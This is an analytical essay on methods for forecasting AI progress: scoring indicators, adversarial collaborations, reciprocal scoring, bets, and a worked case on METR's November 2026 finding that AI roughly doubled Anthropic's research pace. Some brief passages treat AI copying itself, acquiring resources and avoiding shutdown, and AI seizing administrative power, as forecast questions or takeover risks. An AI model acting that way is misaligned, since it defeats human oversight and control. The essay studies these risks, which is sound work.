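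The Forecasting Research Institute uses the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. If U is the long-term claim and c is the indicator, the value of information is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Dividing by the VOI of learning U itself turns this into a percentage of the maximum. The legal question gets 14% on this measure. The two versions differ most for very small probabilities, where the logarithmic one gives much more credit for a move from 0.1% to 0.2%.

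Ruth can also check whether the answer to a question would be likely to bring her closer to Pavel, who gives her claim 10%. Suppose he thinks the legal question has a 20% chance of a yes, and would raise his estimate for her claim to 34% after a yes and lower it to 4% after a no. The gap between them, now 22 points, would stay the same after a yes, with Ruth at 56% and Pavel at 34%. After a no it would shrink to 12 points, with Ruth at 16% and Pavel at 4%. If they take 29% as a compromise between their chances of a yes, the expected gap is about 15 points. Most of the convergence comes from Ruth lowering her estimate when the ability fails to appear.

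### Conditional trees

Thinking of good indicators is harder than scoring them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event, at least 10% likely by some earlier date, that would change this probability a lot. Next, the interviewer asked the person to assume that event had happened and name another at a later date, and so on, which produced a branching diagram for each person.

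The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much learning the outcome of each would change their views. They compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best of them was about AI systems in some country taking over administrative power, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. It had 3.6% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

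These scores depend on what eight people said they would believe later. Nobody will know until 2030 whether they change their minds as they predicted. The forecasts were also unusually hard to make because they involved tiny probabilities and conditions many years away. The forecasters made some of them quickly. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the best indicators, paired with the question about 2100, to public forecasts.

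The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Ruth could do this with a few people who disagree with her. She should probably also ask how they break the problem down, because two people may answer the same conditional questions by reasoning through quite different steps. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using another person's breakdown with one's own probabilities.

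### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were concerned about AI discussed whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

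The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side. The participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones.

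The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could state the other's best arguments fairly well. The two sides did disagree about what would happen by 2030. For example, the median concerned participant thought it 80% likely that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, while the median sceptic thought it 10% likely. But no single question about 2030 explained much of their disagreement about 2100. The question expected to bring them closest together was whether METR or a similar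 group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, with forecasts of 0.2% and 22.9%, a yes would widen the gap to about 30 points and a no would narrow it to about 19. By the institute's measure, the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average.

Some questions would be expected to widen the disagreement between the two sides. If several respected alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Each side's most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

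The two sides also differed about the longer term. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant).

Part of the result follows from arithmetic. As Rosenberg and colleagues note, someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, because the average of her possible future forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. Similarly, Pavel, whose forecast is 10%, can expect at most a 20% chance of reaching 50% before the question resolves. If a sceptic can't name a likely event that would change his mind, the reason may be that his forecasts are consistent.

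Later work has mostly confirmed that such discussions achieve little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither specialists nor superforecasters changed the other group's views much during four months of the larger 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the 2023 project in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, again emphasizing its limits.

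Some of the cruxes have also begun to resolve. One was whether AI would solve novel maths problems by 2030, which the median sceptic thought 20% likely and the median concerned participant 10%. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. If that counts as a yes, it came years early, but by the participants' own answers it should hardly change their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. The median concerned participant would put it slightly lower after a yes, at 20% rather than about 24%.

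Ruth's situation is more promising in one respect. Her question resolves in two years instead of 77, so events in 2027 should bear on it much more closely. But she shouldn't expect longer discussions to persuade Pavel. Their meetings would be more useful if they drew up a short list of events and each committed to forecasts in advance.

### Predicting other forecasters

Researchers can also reward people for predicting something observable today. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reward each forecaster for predicting another group's forecasts. If a forecaster reports r and the other group's median is m, a simple version would penalize her by (r − m)². She expects the others to aim for the truth, so her best guess at their answer is often her best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as the point on which everyone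 can expect to converge.

One of the paper's two studies used questions with real outcomes. People randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the reciprocal-scoring participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters. The study therefore shows that predicting a reliable group's forecasts helps, but is weaker evidence that two groups predicting each other's forecasts will stay accurate. In the other study, two teams of experienced forecasters did predict each other's forecasts of how COVID-19 policies would affect deaths, but nobody could observe the true effects.

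The method rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answer, so it works badly for someone with an unusual view. If Ruth believes the probability is 32% but expects the other group to say 12%, she does best by reporting 12%, and her forecast leaves out anything she noticed that the others missed. The method encourages people to find evidence that a diligent stranger would also find, which makes it a poor test of private conviction. Anyone using it should ask forecasters for their own probability as well as their prediction of the other group's.

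The 2022 tournament asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of other people's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts (the top fifth) put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. The corresponding figures for experts were 1.1% and 32%. The author takes this as a sign that people who understand their opponents' arguments tend to expect less risk. That may be right, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do. If most estimates are low, someone with a low estimate can predict the others well without understanding the arguments behind them.

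### The truth serum and the "surprisingly popular" answer

Two related methods compare what people answer with what they expect others to answer. Dražen Prelec, who studies decision-making, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 and, with two colleagues, the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017.

Suppose everyone knows that a claim has an even chance of being true, and that 40% of people will see evidence for it if it is true, while 10% will see misleading evidence for it if it is false. By Bayes' rule, people who have seen evidence think the claim 80% likely and answer yes, and they expect 34% of people to do the same. People who have seen none think it 40% likely and answer no, and they expect 22% to answer yes.

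If the claim is true, 40% of people answer yes, while on average they predicted that 27% would. If it is false, 10% answer yes, while the average prediction was 23%. Most people answer no in both cases, so a majority vote cannot show whether the claim is true. The surprisingly popular rule can, because it picks whichever answer is more common than people predicted, and that answer is yes only when the claim is true.

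The truth serum uses the same comparison to reward honesty. Someone who gives answer k scores

ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j),

where x_j is the share of people who give answer j, y_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is her own prediction. The sum is highest when her predictions are exactly right. The other term rewards answers that are more common than people expected. In the example, if the claim is true, it gives 0.42 to people who said yes and −0.20 to those who said no. A person who has seen no evidence doesn't know which case she is in. She expects about 0.02 from honestly saying no and −0.33 from saying yes, so it pays her to be honest.

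The rule has beaten majority voting on questions with known answers, such as whether a city is the capital of its state, but it could mislead when applied to AI forecasts. If the slow camp seldom meets anyone from the fast camp, panellists will probably underestimate the fast camp's size, and "TED-AI by 2028" will be surprisingly popular whether or not the fast camp is right. In the example, everyone knew how many people would say yes if the claim were true and how many if it were false, but nobody knows how many of LEAP's members would now expect TED-AI by 2028 if it were in fact going to arrive by then. The truth serum also rewards honest opinions, which can all be wrong.

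### Letting a future panel decide

When no measurement will settle a question, survey organizers can name a panel to vote on it later. The forecasts can then be scored, but forecasters are predicting how the panel will vote.

For LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After critics objected, it corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

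An expert's forecast of the panel's vote can differ greatly from her own probability. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%, which is also her best answer if the institute scores her by squared error. If it scored her by absolute error, her best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two shares. Some panellists probably gave a plain probability instead, as at least one later said he had, and readers can't separate the two kinds of answer in the published averages. The institute reasonably wanted a question it could score, but it could have asked for the probability as well.

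LEAP's AGI question is better in this respect because it concerns whether more than half of the panel will agree, so the answers are probabilities, although they also reflect the chance that the panel is mistaken. Suppose a panel has a 90% chance of recognising TED-AI if it exists and a 5% chance of announcing it wrongly if it doesn't. Ruth's 32% then stays at 32%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Someone who gives TED-AI a 2% chance should forecast a 7% chance of a yes vote, and most of that 7% comes from the chance of a wrong announcement. Forecasts of the vote are therefore least informative about claims that people think very unlikely.

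### Testing the method on the past

Ruth can test her method by forecasting November 2026 using only what was known in August 2025, when GPT-5 had just reached a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Over those fifteen months, Greenblatt's long-run doubling time of 210 days gives a horizon of about 11 hours, and his faster 2025 figure of 135 days gives about 25 hours. The November chart shows around 40 hours, so even the faster forecast was too low by about 0.7 doublings.

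Ruth would have come closer with a doubling time of four months, which gives 32 hours. But METR's data showed that rate only after more models had come out, so using it would be cheating. People do this without noticing, because someone who knows how 2026 went will find reasons why the fast line was the obvious choice. Ruth should therefore fix the rule for choosing a line first, then run it from several starting dates, since one good result could easily be luck. METR also changed its tasks in between.

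Testing AI forecasters this way requires great care because they can't set aside what they learned in training. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's parameters may contain the answers to past questions and that testers can't rely on the stated end date of its training data. Web searches restricted to earlier dates can also return later information.

Forecasts of unprecedented events can't be tested against past cases. Ruth can test her extrapolation of time horizons against past data many times, but no AI has yet taken over most remote jobs. The closest she can get is to collect old predictions that a machine that passed some test would soon do the related job, such as Hinton's about radiologists, and count how many came true.

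### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

The 2022 tournament allowed a partial check on whether people with good short-run records are also better guides to the long run, since its participants had made both kinds of forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

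The study shows that the better short-run forecasters disagree about the long run, so we can't use their records to choose between long-run views. Short-run skill may still help with long-run forecasting, but the study couldn't test this because nobody knows yet which estimates for 2100 are accurate.

Even that conclusion is tentative, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If only 30% of the variation in participants' scores reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.22. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

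Rosenberg and colleagues cite a little evidence about longer periods. In research by Philip Tetlock and others, experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some kinds of political question, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. Ruth's deadline is close to that shorter range, so the tournament's result is less discouraging for her than for someone forecasting 2100.

### Conditional and causal forecasts by AI systems

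Scoring indicators requires many conditional forecasts, and an AI can produce thousands of them for little money. Ruth first has to decide whether she wants it to answer a conditional question or a causal one. "If governments pass strict AI laws in 2027, how likely is TED-AI by the end of 2028?" is conditional. The answer might be high, because governments might pass the laws in response to alarming progress. "Would passing the laws make TED-AI less likely?" is causal. The conditional answer is enough for an early indicator, but a lawmaker deciding whether to pass the laws needs the causal one.

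Alexander describes a way to estimate the effect of one factor from conditional forecasts. A forecaster lists the other factors that might matter, makes a conditional forecast for every combination of them, and compares cases that differ only in the factor of interest. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but not for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. The method also depends on the forecaster having listed the factors that matter.

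Researchers can't observe true conditional probabilities in the real world, which runs only once, but they can in a game that can be replayed. Lee and colleagues used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. They ran eight games with five computer-controlled players each, paused each game at turn 60, and replayed it from that point 1,000 times. If a city fell in 300 of the replays, its true probability of falling was 30%. They gave 24 AI models a written report of each game, asked for a forecast, revealed one fact about what happened later, and asked again.

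When the fact mattered, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often adjusted by the wrong amount, and on average the new fact didn't improve their forecasts. Their typical error afterwards was about 35 percentage points. A baseline that ignored the fact and used the average probability of the same kind of event in the other games had a typical error of about 25 points, and no model beat it. Someone who ignored the fact but started with the correct probability would have been off by about 12 points, so much of the models' error came from their original forecasts.

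The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The baseline drew on other games that the models had no access to, and Lee and colleagues ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Systems built for forecasting might do much better.

Freeciv would also suit causal questions, because researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing. So far, though, Lee and colleagues have tested causal forecasts in a simulated epidemic. They told the models that 25%, 50% or 90% of a population would receive a vaccine and asked how many people would then catch the disease. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models did better. But when there was no vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat the standard epidemic equations, which used only the information in the report.

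In these tests, the models often set their upper estimates too low. When they forecast quantities far ahead in Freeciv, the result was above their 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have been 25%. For historical US measles cases, the figure was 82%. If AI forecasters tend to make this error, they may also underestimate how far a time horizon could grow when they forecast AI timelines, though neither measles nor Freeciv is much like AI research.

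We don't yet know whether better models will fix this. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) concludes from an earlier set of Freeciv tests that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. Freeciv games mix steady growth with sudden wars and conquests, and a model that is good at spotting a pattern can be too sure that the pattern will last. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another Freeciv benchmark, warns that good scores don't validate policy advice for human societies. For now, Ruth can use an AI to suggest indicators and which way each should shift her view, but she should decide the size of the shift herself.

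### Bets

A bet makes people commit to a claim and a date. Ruth thinks there is a 32% chance that TED-AI will arrive by the end of 2028 and Pavel thinks there is a 10% chance, so both should accept a price of 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. Ruth expects to gain 12 cents by buying and Pavel expects to gain 10 cents by selling. The bet produces a price that both accept, some evidence that they mean what they say, and eventually a record of the result.

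Bets work much less well when the event would change what money is worth. After TED-AI, Ruth might be rich, or unemployed, or dead. Suppose she thinks a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to her in that world as in the ordinary one. The highest price p she should pay then satisfies

0.32 × ¼ × (1 − p) = 0.68 × p,

so p is about 10.5 cents. Anyone who read her probability from that price would think she agreed with Pavel. For human extinction the problem is complete, because no winner could collect.

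Paying in advance partly solves this. Pavel gives Ruth $100 now, and she repays a larger sum if TED-AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028. Leaving interest aside, Ruth expects to gain if the repayment is below $147 and Pavel expects to gain if it is above $111, so they can settle on $130. Ruth gets the money while it is certain to be useful, but Pavel has to trust her to repay him. The sum may also be too small to make either of them think hard, and few people would stake their savings on a question that three judges will decide.

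Famous bets may also be about the wrong question. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor have bet on whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. When McCaslin and colleagues scored popular questions, this one had only 0.27% of the maximum value for the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. Ruth and Pavel would do better to bet on the legal work. That bet pays out at the end of 2027, probably while money still has its ordinary value, and the loser will have a reason to change their forecast a year before it resolves.

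## A worked case: the dispute of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Within a week, a well-known group of forecasters had moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2027. Others who read the report hardly changed their views, and at least one endorsed its findings and then had second thoughts.

### METR's assessment

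According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team that did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR relies on donations and took no payment. It does accept access and free use of models from the companies it assesses, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

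The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. With public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models make this hard to maintain and raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. But when METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than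 other developers do, in which case 1.9 could still be the better guide.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the staff who worked on the assessment held this view, so presumably a few disagreed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

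Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

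Outsiders can argue about the 1.9 and revise their independent impressions in light of it, but they have to take METR's word for the 80%, so that number can change only their all-things-considered beliefs.

There are decent reasons to trust METR here. Mowshowitz says that its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't looking to confirm its own forecast. Anthropic's private figures also support METR's conclusion. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from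 Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's incentives are less clear. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress, which gives it a reason to report a smaller speedup. Its filing for investors said that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has.

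### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

In August the AI Futures Project had hardly changed its dates and was "somewhat more confident" in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that all of them now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 and named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

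They first estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, or roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. That put the real world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive. "Research taste" is their name for skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

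| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained from each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

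These five dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. The methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so a mistake in either could move several of the dates together.

The last method also treats the 1.7 as a fact. When a model gives an observation a chance of only 4%, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a figure if the true speed-up was that large, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. Somebody who fully trusted the August model should then put the probability of a real 1.7-fold speed-up at

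(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

If they had 30% confidence in a different model that gave the speed-up a 30% chance, the combined probability would be 45%. Lifland and colleagues had good reason to doubt their own model and looked for what had gone wrong with it, but reached no strong conclusion. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a model they know has failed in some way they can't yet identify.

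METR's other estimate changes the result even more. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so this result would have given people little reason to change their forecasts.

### How much faster are Anthropic's researchers?

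Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, the methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

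Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so the work has to go 4 to 9 times as fast for progress to go 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra roughly estimates that the work has to go 10 times as fast in total. She thinks this fits surprisingly well with Anthropic staff's reports that AI makes them about 12 times as fast.

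Tadepalli draws the opposite conclusion from a very similar calculation. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings and showed that a sevenfold speed-up of researchers could account for most of the acceleration. Two weeks later he worked out what else a sevenfold speed-up would mean. He used a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

(research work)^0.55 × (experimental computing power)^0.45.

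Work that goes seven times as fast multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of the computing power for experiments would divide it by the same amount. So if the sevenfold figure is right, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that computing power to losing its AI models. By similar reasoning, it should also prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing the models. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree.

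OpenAI has asked its researchers roughly this question. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, that implies work goes about 1.3 times as fast. This figure excludes any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided, and OpenAI may gain less from AI than Anthropic does, but neither seems likely to explain the gap between 1.3 and 7.

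The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already found in a May review that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Tadepalli suspects that people generalise from their best days. He wrote his explainer in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a week without AI, but most of his work didn't speed up fivefold. He also thinks that people who call themselves 12 times as productive wouldn't say they were 1,100% more productive.

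Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, every economic model he tried implies that researchers are more than twice as fast. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

| Evidence | How many times as fast researchers work |
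|---|---|
| What OpenAI's staff would give up, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's output of code | More than 2 |
| Cotra's calculation from doubled progress | About 10 |
| Polls of Anthropic's staff | 12 |

#### More experiments as a rival explanation

AI could account for nearly all of the acceleration if the true figure is near the top of the table. If it is near the bottom, something else must have contributed, and Tadepalli suggests it was more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training, but not in computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks some increase above the trend is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to let them run more experiments.

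The speed-up implied by OpenAI's survey would contribute a factor of 1.10 to 1.12. Multiplying this by 1.24 gives about 1.4, which happens to match METR's estimate with all developers' models but falls well short of 1.9. Tadepalli expects AI's true effect to be somewhat larger than the survey implies. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he assumes that Anthropic increased its computing power for research in proportion to the help it got from AI, and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

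"Due to AI" is ambiguous here. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for those experiments too. But AI speedups and extra computing power lead to different forecasts. AI that speeds up research can help build better AI, which speeds up research further. Extra computing power for experiments has to be bought or taken from other uses, so it can't keep growing above its trend for long. METR's hidden evidence may well settle this, but neither Tadepalli nor his critics can check it.

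### The step that METR didn't measure

Tadepalli's best objection is that METR's assessment is about automating AI research and contains no evidence about whether a SAR would soon lead to TED-AI. This would hold even if METR were right about everything. People with later dates usually doubt that TED-AI would follow soon, because they expect AI to lack data from other fields. In the AI Futures Project's model, the step is one more milestone of AI research, so any speed-up in research brings TED-AI closer. Tadepalli finds a data bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to join the debate. His objection limits what METR's report can prove, but it doesn't show that TED-AI is far off.

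Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, recalls a September guest post in which Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Naam wrote it before METR's report, so it isn't a reply, but his comparison of benchmarks with work inside companies bears directly on this step. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, the tasks on which Naam thinks benchmarks make AI look most capable.

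The philosopher Dan Williams accepts more of the case for rapid progress. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he separates claims about where AI is heading from those about how fast and how far it will go. He expects AI to do more and more AI research, but sympathises with sceptics who think the feedback will be slower, the resulting systems more uneven and the effects on society more gradual. One of his reasons is that the largest and fastest change in human history is a very unusual thing to predict for the next few years, so the prediction needs correspondingly strong evidence.

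This is a good reason to start with a low probability, but someone who has already done that can't use it again to dismiss new evidence. Williams doesn't use it that way, and he concedes that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive and that the forecasting record on AI's abilities seems to favour the people he disagrees with.

### Google DeepMind's evidence

In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

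Tadepalli uses DeepMind's recovery as evidence against METR's explanation. Many people, including him, had stopped counting DeepMind among the leading companies because they thought better internal models would help OpenAI and Anthropic stay ahead. But DeepMind's newest Gemini models did very well on benchmarks in November. If help from AI decided who made progress, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli allows that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models, but he thinks the smaller gap between public models counts against the idea that the leaders' advantage helps them extend their lead.

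Given DeepMind's own explanation for Argon's score, DeepMind's recovery is only weak evidence about how much AI was helping Anthropic. A company can gain ground by spending more on computing power even while AI speeds up research at a rival. The recovery is still a reason to doubt that help from AI decides which company leads.

### Who moved, and why

Tadepalli's final objection is that people are suspiciously quick to change their minds in one direction. Some wrote that METR's report had made them feel physically ill. Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint. He changed his own view only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing for months, and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He thinks anyone who had to change their view a lot in November had already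 made a mistake.

Both complaints could be fair. A forecaster who moves a lot on expected news had the wrong forecast earlier, and moving only on alarming news will leave a forecaster too alarmed. Mowshowitz thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no real chance, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

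Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about a third if nobody slows down, a higher figure than many expected. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that year was nearer 10% than 1%. The next day, Häggström (2026, *Timelines are getting crazy short*) cited the interview as a further reason to shorten his own timelines, because Christiano's words "carry considerable weight". This deference may be sensible, but it means the two opinions together provide much less evidence than two independent ones would.

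Late in the month, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. They disagreed less than their host had expected. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, thus gives this event about the same chance before 2029 that LEAP's median expert gave AGI by 2039. The events differ somewhat, but the range of opinion among people who follow the subject full-time now lies almost entirely above LEAP's spring forecast.

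### A forecaster who began at 15%

Ruth's 32% was for the end of 2028, but the dispute was about the end of 2027, so this case uses another imaginary forecaster, Ines. On 4 November she gave TED-AI a 15% chance of arriving before 2028. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Her 15% is the product of a 30% chance of a SAR before 2028 and a 50% chance that, if one arrives, TED-AI follows before the year ends. METR's report is evidence about the first probability, but people disagree most about the second.

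To decide how much the report should change her view, Ines lists three things that could have been happening at Anthropic. She estimates how likely each was if a SAR is coming before 2028, how likely each was if it isn't, and how likely METR was to publish such a report in each case.

| What was happening at Anthropic | If a SAR is coming before 2028 | If not | Chance of such a report |
|---|---|---|---|
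| AI was causing a large and lasting speed-up | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| Progress was faster, mainly because of more experiments | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Progress was hardly faster | 25% | 65% | 10% |

If a SAR is coming, the chance of the report was

0.5 × 70% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%.

If it isn't, the same calculation gives 23.5%. The report is therefore about twice as likely in the first case, which raises her probability of a SAR from 30% to 46%. She keeps the last step at 50%, which gives 23% for TED-AI.

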